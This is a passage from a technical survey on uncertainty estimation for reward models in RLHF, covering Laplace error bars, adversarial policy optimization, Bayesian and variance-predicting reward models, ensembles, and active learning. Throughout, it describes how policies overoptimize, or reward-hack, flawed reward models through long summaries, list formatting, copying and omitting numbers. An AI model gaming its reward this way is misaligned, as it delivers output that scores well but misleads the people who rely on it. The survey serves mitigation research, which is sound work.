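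One could instead draw weights from the Gaussian and run the real network with each draw, but Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which the linearized version predicts better. The Gaussian fits the posterior only near the peak, and a draw far from the peak can give weights with which the real network predicts poorly.

### Laplace error bars in best-of-n sampling

In 2024 Yang and colleagues applied this method, known as Laplace-LoRA, to reward models. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and human preferences. They fine-tuned a policy with 1.4 billion parameters on 10,000 demonstrations and had it write two responses to each prompt. The gold model labelled which response was better. They then trained a proxy reward model with 70 million parameters on these labels, using LoRA corrections of rank 8.

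For the test, they took 1,000 new prompts and sampled 12,500 responses to each. To find the average gold score for a given n, they sorted each prompt's responses by proxy score and calculated how often each would rank first among all possible subsets of size n, instead of repeatedly drawing n responses. This uses the samples efficiently when n is small. At n = 12,500, where the bound on the KL divergence is 8.4, each prompt has only one subset, so that end of the curve would be based on 1,000 selected responses.

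They tried two penalties, k times the standard deviation and k times the variance. With k = 1, a standard deviation of 0.10 gives a penalty of 0.10 under the first and 0.01 under the second, while a standard deviation of 3 gives penalties of 3 and 9. The variance penalty therefore barely changes the scores of familiar responses but lowers those of very uncertain ones much more.

Without a penalty, the gold score rose and then began to fall at large n. Both penalties gave considerably better gold scores, and the deduction grew with the KL divergence, as expected if stronger selection picks less familiar responses. The two penalties performed similarly for k between 1 and 10, though the variance penalty was perhaps slightly better at low divergence. In tests with k up to 30, performance dropped more with the standard deviation penalty, so the variance penalty appears easier to tune. Yang and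 colleagues present these results as curves and give no single figure for the gain.

A small ensemble without Laplace error bars also did much better than the single model, and adding the error bars improved it further. The combined method subtracts a penalty from the members' average score. This penalty treats the members' errors as independent, which shrinks the error bar. For example, five members that each have a standard deviation of 1 get a combined standard deviation of 0.45. The penalty also doesn't depend on how much the members' scores differ, so it uses only part of the evidence an ensemble provides.

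The paper's conclusion claims that the method also gave the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but the paper reports results only for best-of-n. That is an easier test, because best-of-n only selects among responses sampled from the original policy, and these rarely resemble the compliance loop. If the reward includes an uncertainty penalty, reinforcement learning also favors responses whose uncertainty the model underestimates.

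### Training a policy against the error bars

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, did train policies, using error bars from the last layer only. They argue that pretraining makes the features general, while the head learns from the preference data alone and is therefore the weak point. Their error bar for a response with features e is

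U = b √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

The sum runs over every response in the preference data, and b sets the width of the confidence region. The form is the same as in the Laplace approximation, except that M sums over individual responses and H sums over the differences between paired responses. Suppose every response in 1,000 comparisons has the value 1 on some feature. The comparisons then give no information about the feature's weight, so the Laplace standard deviation stays at 1.0. But the feature enters M 2,000 times, so the corresponding value is 0.02b. This does no harm while new responses also have the value 1, but U can be far too small if the policy starts to vary the feature.

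Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the reward's error for an infinitely wide network is at most U plus a constant that allows for errors in the features. They drop the constant in practice because it is the same for every response, so their method does not protect against an unfamiliar response that has the same features as a familiar one.

They first checked whether U rises when the proxy goes wrong. A 13-billion-parameter gold model labelled the data for a 7-billion-parameter proxy, and they corrupted 30% of the labels. They then trained policies with PPO for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty, once on dialogues from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset and once on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarize. On both, U grew with the gap between proxy and gold scores. Three 3-billion-parameter reward models, together roughly the size of the proxy, gave a less reliable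 signal on the summaries. A Gaussian process, another Bayesian method, did about as well as U on dialogues, but on summaries its uncertainty jumped between steps 100 and 500, when the proxy and gold scores still agreed.

Their training method, AdvPO, does not deduct U from each response. It imagines an adversary that picks one set of head weights for the whole policy, from within the confidence region. Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus the average features of some reference responses, for which Zhang and colleagues used the preferred responses in the dataset. The adversary reduces the policy's average lead over the references to

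ŵ · g − b √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

Training maximizes this amount minus the usual KL penalty. The method is less pessimistic than a separate deduction for each response, because uncertainties can cancel. Suppose the policy writes two kinds of response equally often, and relative to the references one has +1 of an untested feature and the other −1. Separate deductions would penalize both. But any weight on the feature that makes one kind worse makes the other better by the same amount, so the average stays the same and AdvPO deducts nothing. Half of the responses could still be poor, because AdvPO only guards against a low average.

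For the final comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences and used a KL coefficient of 0.05. The comparison used 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts to summarize. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, in both orders. If its two judgments conflicted or it rated the pair a tie, three people voted.

| Method and opponent | Dialogues: win / tie / loss (%) | Summaries: win / tie / loss (%) |
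|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response, against PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| AdvPO, against PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO, against PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| AdvPO, against AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |
| AdvPO, against a penalty from three 3B reward models | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |

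The lead over PPO on summaries falls from 57 percentage points to 16 when PPO also gets the reference responses, so 16 points is a better estimate of what the uncertainty contributed. If the two methods were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten with so few prompts. The dialogue results point the same way, and both results together would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred.

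Zhang and colleagues also chose the final version of each policy differently. For PPO, they took the version with the highest reward on validation prompts, which a policy can reach by exploiting the reward model. For AdvPO, they looked for a high reward without a continuous rise in uncertainty. Part of the gain may therefore come from using uncertainty to decide when to stop training, which would be a useful and much simpler way to use the same error bars.

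### Changing the features themselves

Error bars on fixed features cannot separate good writing from superficial cues if the features mix the two. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, treat the features themselves as uncertain during training. Their model describes each response by a list of non-negative factors θ and gives each factor a non-negative global weight Φ. The reward is θ · Φ. Priors push most factors and weights towards zero, so few of them affect any one score.

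Both θ and Φ have probability distributions. Duan and colleagues associate the spread of θ with aleatoric uncertainty and the spread of Φ with epistemic uncertainty. They approximate the posterior with variational inference, choosing a convenient family of distributions and adjusting its parameters. Training maximizes the expected log-probability of the recorded choices minus η times the KL divergence from the priors. The standard derivation gives the term for each response's own factors a weight of 1, but Duan and colleagues got the best balance with η = 0.00001, so the spread of θ is not that of a standard posterior. The method relies mainly on sparsity for protection and makes no explicit deduction for uncertainty.

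The new method produced a better reward model than ordinary fine-tuning when both were used to train a 2-billion-parameter model on 40,000 comparisons. Accuracy rose from 68.8% to 74.2% on held-out comparisons, and from 70.3% to 83.6% on HHH-Alignment, a test set from a different source. In a set of hard cases where the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. In another test, the factors alone would have misranked about a quarter of the pairs, and the global weights corrected the order. With best-of-n sampling, the ordinary model showed overoptimization, while the new one stayed aligned with the gold reward.

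The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. Duan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model and used it with PPO on two 8-billion-parameter policies, then tested each policy on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. They report that average accuracy rose from 62.8% to 75.0% for the first policy and from 55.7% to 62.3% for the second. The averages after training match the eight listed scores, but the listed scores before training average 67.5% and 62.1%, so the first policy gained 7.5 points and the second about 0.2.

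Nearly all of the first policy's gain came from two benchmarks, the trivia test TriviaQA and the reading test RACE. For the second policy, four of the five rival reward models have a higher average when the averages are recalculated in the same way. These benchmarks also test overoptimization only indirectly, since a policy can exploit a reward model and still answer trivia questions as well as before.

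Duan and colleagues also compared the first policy's answers with those of the model it started from. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy in 50% of cases and the original model in 22%. Two human experts, who judged 50 pairs, preferred the trained policy in 51% and the original in 31%. This confirms that training improved the answers, but it can't show how much the Bayesian part contributed, because the original model hadn't been trained by reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model.

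### Models that predict their own variance

Another approach gives the reward model a second output for the standard deviation. This adds almost no computation, but the output may measure disagreement between raters rather than a lack of data, which is what the Laplace standard deviation measures.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) make this distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*. Their model, URM, learns from numerical ratings and predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. They treat its variance as aleatoric. They estimate epistemic uncertainty by training three copies of the model and measuring the largest disagreement between them.

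Whether σ estimates the spread of the ratings depends on the training objective. Under maximum likelihood, it does. If half the raters give a response 2 and half give it 4, the best values are μ = 3 and σ = 1, whether there are ten raters or a thousand. Lou and colleagues' other objective is the squared distance between the rating R and a score drawn from the predicted distribution. Its average over draws is (μ − R)² + σ², which is smallest when σ is zero, however much the raters disagree.

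The second objective nevertheless produced the more accurate reward models. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the models trained with it from two starting models scored 92.9 and 89.9, compared with 91.7 and 87.6 for maximum likelihood. Models with no variance output scored 92.0 and 88.3. The accuracy gain is therefore not evidence that σ measures disagreement. However, Lou and colleagues report that low-uncertainty scores were more reliable and that policies improved more when training relied on them.

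*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, from 2025, learns the standard deviation from ordinary comparisons. PURM gives each response a Gaussian reward distribution and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the difference between two such rewards. Suppose the chosen response has a mean score two points higher than the rejected one. The model gives that choice a probability of 88% if the difference has a standard deviation of zero, and 72% if it has a standard deviation of 3. If the chosen response is instead two points lower, the same increase in standard deviation raises the probability from 12% to 28%. Maximum likelihood therefore narrows the distributions for pairs that the model ranks correctly and widens them for pairs it gets wrong.

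σ therefore reflects the model's mistakes on the training data, which may come from rater disagreement, mislabelled pairs or a poor fit. A response unlike any in the data produces no mistakes during training, so the model has to extrapolate its σ, just as it extrapolates its score. The data on a single pair also don't determine the gap and the spread separately. A gap of 2 with a standard deviation of 3 and a gap of 0.94 with no spread both predict about 72%.

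PURM's uncertainty measure is not σ itself but the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses. For two Gaussians it is

√(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions but only 0.04 if both standard deviations are 1 and the means are five points apart. A response whose score is far above all the others therefore counts as certain, although an extreme score is a typical sign of overoptimization. A larger σ can also lower the overlap. Two distributions with equal means and standard deviations of 1 overlap by 1, but if one standard deviation rises to 3, the overlap falls to 0.77.

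When the researchers reversed a growing share of the training labels, the overlap measure rose until half were reversed, then fell as the model became confident in the opposite preference. The measure was also 48% to 110% higher on five unfamiliar datasets of mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on familiar chat. But overlap also rises when a model gives a whole set of responses similar scores, which could happen in both tests without any change in σ, so the results do not establish that σ detects missing data.

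The measure still helped in training. The researchers trained the reward models on half of their preference data and used the other half to train a separate model to stand in for true quality. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO and, from step 100, subtracted from the reward ten times the overlap with up to 10,000 recent samples. With an ordinary reward model, the validation score began to fall after about 1,500 steps. With PURM, it rose until about step 3,000 and peaked higher than with either the ordinary model or an ensemble of five ordinary models. When asked how to get clothes for free, the policy from the ordinary run ended up condemning the question as unethical, while the PURM policy suggested thrift stores and online communities.

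Most of this benefit came from the penalty. Without it, PURM was only slightly better than the ordinary model, and with a penalty ten times larger, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

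## Ensembles of reward models and the mistakes their members share

An ensemble can cover a wider range of reward models than the Laplace approximation, which covers only those close to the one that training found. Developers train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, which set the starting values of the new weights and the order of the data. They treat the spread of the members' scores for a response as the error bar on its reward.

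If the members were independent draws from the posterior, their average would estimate its mean and their spread its standard deviation, but ordinary training does not produce such draws. In the example of the linear head with two features, the 400 comparisons varied only the first feature. Training on them leaves each member's second weight at its random starting value, so the members disagree about it as much as they did before training, and the range of starting values acts as the prior. This disagreement can reveal that data are missing, but training that steadily shrinks all weights would remove it by bringing every member's second weight to zero. The first weight ends up almost the same in every member because they all fit the same comparisons. The Laplace approximation gives that weight a standard deviation of 0.10, so the ensemble understates the uncertainty that remains where data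 exist.

### Giving the scores a common zero

The members' scores are comparable only if they have the same zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the Bradley-Terry model determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so each member's scores for that prompt may be offset by a different constant.

Suppose one model gives responses A and B scores of 1 and −1, and another gives them −0.5 and 0.5. The average favors A by 0.5, and so does the minimum, which is −0.5 for A and −1 for B. Adding 10 to both of the first model's scores leaves the averages 0.5 apart, but the minimum now comes from the second model for both responses, so it favors B. The standard deviation, which was 0.75 for both responses, becomes 5.75 for A and 4.25 for B, so a penalty on it would lower A's score more than B's.

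Eisenstein and colleagues solve this by adding a small penalty to the training loss, 0.01 times (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))², which pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The constants can vary from prompt to prompt, so subtracting each model's overall average would not be enough. Reward models that learn from labels on individual responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, have no free constant.

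### Five reward models against a gold model

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose between them. In a second version of the dataset, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree.

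Each ensemble had five reward models, with 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. All five started from the same pretrained language model and were trained on the same comparisons, so they differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. Coste and colleagues did not split the data among the members, because reward models trained on less data perform worse. They combined the scores in three ways, using the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues' pessimistic formula later unified these three methods.

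The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With clean labels, all three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. With noisy labels, the gain reached about 75% (70% in the paper's abstract). Averaging the members' rewards still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, but the other two rules did not.

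In PPO without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's lowest score and penalizing variance both reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which prevented much of the improvement.

Percentage gains in a reward score depend on where the score's zero is set, so win rates are easier to interpret. The table gives the share of prompts on which the gold model rated the ensemble's result higher than a single reward model's, where 50% would mean no difference.

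| Rule | 44M, clean labels: best-of-n / PPO (%) | 44M, noisy labels: best-of-n / PPO (%) | 1.3B, noisy labels: best-of-n / PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 54.9 / 58.1 | 57.8 / 60.2 | 72.3 / 56.2 |
| Lowest score | 57.1 / 59.4 | 58.3 / 62.2 | 71.2 / 62.9 |
| Average − 0.5 × variance | 57.2 / 60.2 | 58.2 / 63.0 | 73.8 / 63.1 |

When the reward models had almost as many parameters as the policy, all three rules had a larger advantage in best-of-n. In PPO, the lowest score and the variance penalty kept their advantage, but the win rate for the average fell from 60.2% to 56.2%. Ensembles of four and five members performed similarly, and both usually did better than ensembles of three.

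With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores rose about 2.5-fold during training when PPO maximized their average, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. Maximizing the average therefore moved the policy towards responses on which the members disagreed, presumably because some of them overrated those responses. Validation loss did not predict overoptimization. Among reward models used individually, the one with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did.

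### Five pretraining runs and human labels

Because Coste and colleagues' reward models all came from one pretrained network, they may have inherited the same blind spots. Gleave and Irving had suspected such a problem in 2022, after a negative result with ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues tested the idea in a study revised in 2024. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. Fine-tuning each copy five times gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

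Two of the tasks used human comparisons, the first between summaries of Reddit posts from TL;DR and the second between helpful dialogues from Anthropic's dataset. In the third task, the policy wrote short summaries of news articles, and the reward models scored the summaries for factual consistency. The 25 reward models for each task were almost equally accurate on held-out examples. For instance, the models with 3 billion parameters had an average accuracy of 71.4% on the Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

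The reward models' scores diverged when one of the models was used to select the responses. Eisenstein and colleagues used each model to pick the best of 64 summaries, then scored that summary with the other models. The table shows how much higher the chosen summary scored than a random one.

| Size | Model that made the choice | Models from the same pretraining run | Models from other pretraining runs |
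|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| 770M | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| 3B | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

Reward models from the same pretraining run as the model that made the choice confirmed 89% to 94% of the apparent gain, while models from other runs confirmed only 74% to 80%. Part of the gain confirmed by the first group therefore came from errors they shared with the model that made the choice. Larger models did not close the gap. Two models with 3 billion parameters picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases if they shared a pretraining run, and in 26% if they did not. PPO increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty.

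A likely reason is that all five models start fine-tuning from the same pretrained features. If those features hardly separate an unfamiliar response from familiar ones, the models will probably extrapolate to it in similar ways. A model from a different pretraining run may represent the response differently, so its errors are more likely to differ.

This made a clear difference when Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the scores of five reward models. The next table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the best-of-n response higher than a response sampled from the fine-tuned policy without selection, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for dialogues.

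| Task and size | Single model (%) | Ensemble, same pretraining (%) | Ensemble, different pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Summaries, 770M | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Summaries, 3B | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Dialogues, 220M | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Dialogues, 770M | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Dialogues, 3B | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

The choice of aggregation rule mattered less. For summaries with 3-billion-parameter models from different pretraining runs, win rates ranged from 88.3% using the lowest score to 90.0% using the average. More cautious rules did slightly better only on summaries with smaller models.

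In PPO, weakening the KL penalty showed how far each reward could withstand optimization. These are the larger model's average scores for dialogue responses, again with averaged ensembles:

| β | 220M: single | 220M: same pretraining | 220M: different pretraining | 3B: single | 3B: same pretraining | 3B: different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
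| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.02 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |
| 0.01 | not run | not run | not run | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.65 |

With the smallest reward models, ensembles of models from different pretraining runs prevented most of the collapse at β = 0.025, but the score still fell below its peak. With the largest reward models, the score appeared to keep improving with ensembles even at β = 0.01.

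That appearance was partly misleading, because the larger T5 model had learned from the same comparisons as the ensembles and could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons, as a second judge of the responses. PaLM 2 also judged the ensembles' results better than those of single models, but its judgments showed more cases in which quality fell as the policy moved further from the reference policy.

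### Mistakes that every member made

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at how training had changed the policies' writing, using reward models with 770 million parameters and averaging over different pretraining runs. In dialogues, the share of answers in list format rose to about half. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data, so the comparisons gave no obvious reason to favor them. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual errors easier to avoid but the summary less useful.

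Policies trained against individual members changed in the same ways, so averaging the members' scores could not correct the errors. The habit of writing lists varied slightly more between members. Training against three of the five raised the share of lists to about half, as did training against the average. A more cautious way of combining the scores might have limited that habit, but Eisenstein and colleagues plot only the average. On the news summaries, where the same easy method earned high scores from every member, ensembles brought little improvement of any kind.

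Members of an ensemble can agree on a large difference in reward by extrapolating from a mild preference in the data. Suppose people have compared summaries of 20 to 40 words and have usually chosen the longer one. Five reward models learn to add between 0.095 and 0.105 points per word. They then predict that a summary of 100 words will score 6.65 to 7.35 points more than one of 30 words. The predictions are close together, even though the comparisons included no summaries longer than 40 words. A Laplace approximation with the same feature would fail in the same way, because every hypothesis it covers adds a fixed amount per word.

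Eisenstein and colleagues give a similar explanation. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses, but they underestimate it far from the training data, where optimization can take the policy. The researchers recommend methods that explicitly represent distance from the training data.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models. They differ on how much overoptimization remains, partly because of the labels. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model defines quality, so a habit that this model wrongly scores highly would count as an improvement. The reversed labels also differ from many human errors. If labels are reversed regardless of content, they contain no consistent preference, and they affect each member somewhat differently. Averaging removes these errors well, which fits the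 larger gains with noisy labels. But if human annotators favor longer answers across thousands of comparisons, every member learns the same preference.

The source of diversity cannot explain why Coste and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion than Eisenstein and colleagues. Their ensembles shared one pretrained network, the design that did worse in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, and would probably have done better with several pretrained networks.

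The two studies differed more in their evaluations. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score for 3,000 PPO steps, except in one noisy-label experiment, which they ran for 10,000 steps and in which the ensembles stayed stable. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at each value of β. They argue that a policy halfway through a run may not yet have reached the highest score possible at its distance from the reference policy. They also used a judge from outside the training data and measured specific patterns in the text.

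Coste and colleagues' sample answers contain errors that a gold score can miss. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model repeated several times that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained on the ensemble's lowest score and the one trained with the variance penalty avoided this repetition, but they placed Seattle-Tacoma airport 43 and 70 miles from the city, both far too high. Reward models with 44 million parameters probably cannot detect such an error, so their scores would not differ because of it.

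### What disagreement cannot detect

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why averaging reward models helps. It proves that a policy's improvement on the learned reward carries over to the true reward if the two rewards are close, on average, over the original model's responses. Averaging brings the learned reward closer to the true one when the members' errors cancel, but an error that all the members share stays in the average however many members there are.

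Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error. In the simplest version, member j's error on a response is c + uⱼ, where c is common to all J members and the uⱼ are independent. Then

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

The shared error does not appear in the second formula. Consider three ensembles of five members, in which every individual member has an error variance of 2:

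| Shared variance | Individual variance | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The ensemble whose members disagree most has the most accurate average. Within one ensemble, high disagreement on a response can still be a useful warning. But low disagreement across an ensemble may just mean that its members are alike.

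The second ensemble in the table is equivalent to only 1.67 independent members. If an ensemble has J members and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the effective number is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.5, this stays below 2 however many members are added. For Gaussian errors, Afrin and Shihab bound the average overestimate of the best-of-n response by √(2v log n), where v is the variance of the error in the members' average score. At n = 12,500 the bound is about 4.8 for this ensemble, and infinitely many members would lower it only to 4.3.

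Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error shared by every member. Adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The scores and the disagreement among them can therefore be identical whether long summaries are excellent or every reward model overrates them.

Detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, which may have errors of its own. If a single stronger judge is treated as the truth, its independent mistakes will look like shared mistakes of the ensemble. Any mistakes it has in common with the ensemble will go undetected, as may have happened with the larger T5 model in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment. Two judges with independent errors would solve the problem in principle. But when Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different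 model families, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The choice of judge could therefore reverse a result on open-ended tasks, for which developers still use learned reward models.

They also tested the aggregation rules on mathematics problems with known answers. Five evaluators chose among 32 answers from a model with 360 million parameters. On 120 test problems, selecting by average score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for both the lowest score and an uncertainty penalty, a difference well within the statistical error. A perfect selector would have reached about 37%. Across all possible ensembles of the evaluators, going from one member to five raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points. The generator was very weak and the task narrow, so the result is weak evidence about chat,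 but it is consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that the rule for combining scores matters less than the members' errors.

### Attempts to make the members differ

Pretraining several language models takes a lot of compute, so later researchers looked for less demanding ways to make ensemble members differ. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), Zhai, Zhang and colleagues trained five sets of LoRA corrections on one frozen network. They found that different random starts alone gave poor uncertainty estimates, so they added a term to the training objective that rewards differences between the sets.

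Each LoRA correction is a product BA, and the term stacks the members' A matrices into one matrix. It then divides the sum of that matrix's singular values by the square root of the sum of their squares. For two members with one row each, the ratio is 1 when the rows are identical and 1.41 when they are perpendicular and equally long. A higher ratio means the members respond to more varied directions in the network's internal features.

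With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model, accuracy on held-out comparisons was 68.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, 71.0% for a plain LoRA ensemble and 72.0% for an ensemble with the diversity term. With OPT, a much smaller model, accuracy was 69.7% for both ensembles. Zhai and colleagues also report calibration errors near 0.5 for every method, but these errors are hard to interpret. The scores were rescaled so that the largest gap in each test set corresponded to 99% confidence, which means a single extreme pair can determine the scale.

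The diversity term had a clearer effect on the error bars during reinforcement learning. The plain ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly up to a KL divergence of about 50 and then hardly separated good responses from overoptimized ones. With the diversity term, the uncertainty rose gradually throughout training. The policy still overoptimized the diverse ensemble's average, but subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation prevented this on summaries. On both summaries and dialogues, the full method achieved higher gold scores than RLHF with a single, fully fine-tuned reward model. Because the full method combines the ensemble, the diversity term and the penalty, this comparison does not show how much the diversity term contributed to the higher scores.

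The method has two weaknesses as a substitute for a posterior. Members with different weights can still make the same mistake, such as rewarding length, even if they use different features. The training loss also depends only on the members' average score, so if one member's score for a rated response rises by five points and another's falls by five, the fit to the data does not change. The members can therefore disagree even on familiar responses, whereas they would have to agree on these if each had to fit the comparisons by itself.

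Other designs share even more of the network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts several linear heads on one fine-tuned encoder and takes the lowest score. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), researchers found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than linear heads. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' results, in which ensembles did better when their members had less in common.

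Evaluators from different developers should have less in common than copies of one model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tests this with four language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward for a solution was the average, across evaluators, of the log probability of answering "Yes" to a question about it. This average is already fairly cautious. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 90% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 29%.

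The combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, and accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. One of the four evaluators was the model being trained, so the ensemble was not fully independent of the policy. The other three were frozen models from other families, but their scores did not prevent the decline.

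## Using uncertainty to choose which comparisons people label

Under a pessimistic rule, disagreement between reward models lowers a response's score. The same disagreement can instead be a reason to show the response to a person, because a label is most useful where the existing comparisons leave the score uncertain. This is a form of active learning, in which a system chooses which data people label.

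Using uncertainty to choose comparisons is attractive because labelling takes a lot of time. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each take about four years of full-time work. They also describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries, but whose model learned to copy the first sentences of each article. The project's researchers attributed this to time pressure, which had led labellers to treat copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If a system needed fewer labels, people could spend longer on each one.

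### An ensemble that did no better than random choice

Gleave and Irving tested active learning on human comparisons of Reddit summaries from the TL;DR dataset. They hid the labels of 92,858 comparisons and let each method reveal 4,096 of them. For each label, the method chose one comparison from 16 drawn at random.

The reward models had 417 million parameters. Every ensemble member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, randomly initialized last layer, and training then adjusted the whole network. Gleave and Irving also gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 at random for each member, so the members learned from different halves of the data.

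The experiments tested three ways of choosing comparisons. Uncertainty sampling picks the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. The variance rule picks the one on which the ensemble members' probabilities differ most. This version of Thompson sampling draws one member at random and picks the comparison to which that member gives the highest reward. Over five runs, none produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice, either on held-out Reddit summaries or on news summaries.

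Uncertainty sampling has an obvious weakness, because it cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose half of the members give the first summary a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%. On another pair, every member predicts 50%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, but only the first pair's label would help to decide which members are right. Expected information gain captures the difference:

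information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a prediction, which is 1 bit at 50% and falls towards zero as the prediction becomes certain. The gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the first pair and zero for the second. Gleave and Irving think that aleatoric uncertainty in their data varied widely between pairs and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic part. But the variance rule did no better, even though it ignores pairs on which all members predict 50%.

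They therefore checked the error bars directly. They trained one reward model on the full dataset and treated its probabilities as the truth, so they knew exactly how random each label was. They then trained a new ensemble on labels sampled from those probabilities. For each comparison, they measured the ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its prediction and the true probabilities, then checked whether the error was larger on comparisons where the ensemble disagreed more.

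The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error ranks, so a system that requests a label for the pair with the most disagreement will often miss the pair it predicts worst. The reward model's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, so good calibration does not guarantee that the members disagree most where the error is largest.

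Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to that model, but this also limits how much the members can differ. Eisenstein and colleagues later compared different pretraining runs, and their results supported the concern about shared errors. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had reported that a similar variance rule helped in about three quarters of their simulated robotics and Atari tasks, where the networks did not start from a pretrained language model.

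Gleave and Irving also warn that a fixed pool may understate the benefit of active learning, since newly written pairs could be more informative than any in the pool.

### Epistemic neural networks and double Thompson sampling

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had a language model write new responses and found a large benefit. They represented uncertainty with an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input z, called the epistemic index, alongside the prompt and response:

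score = r(x, y | z)

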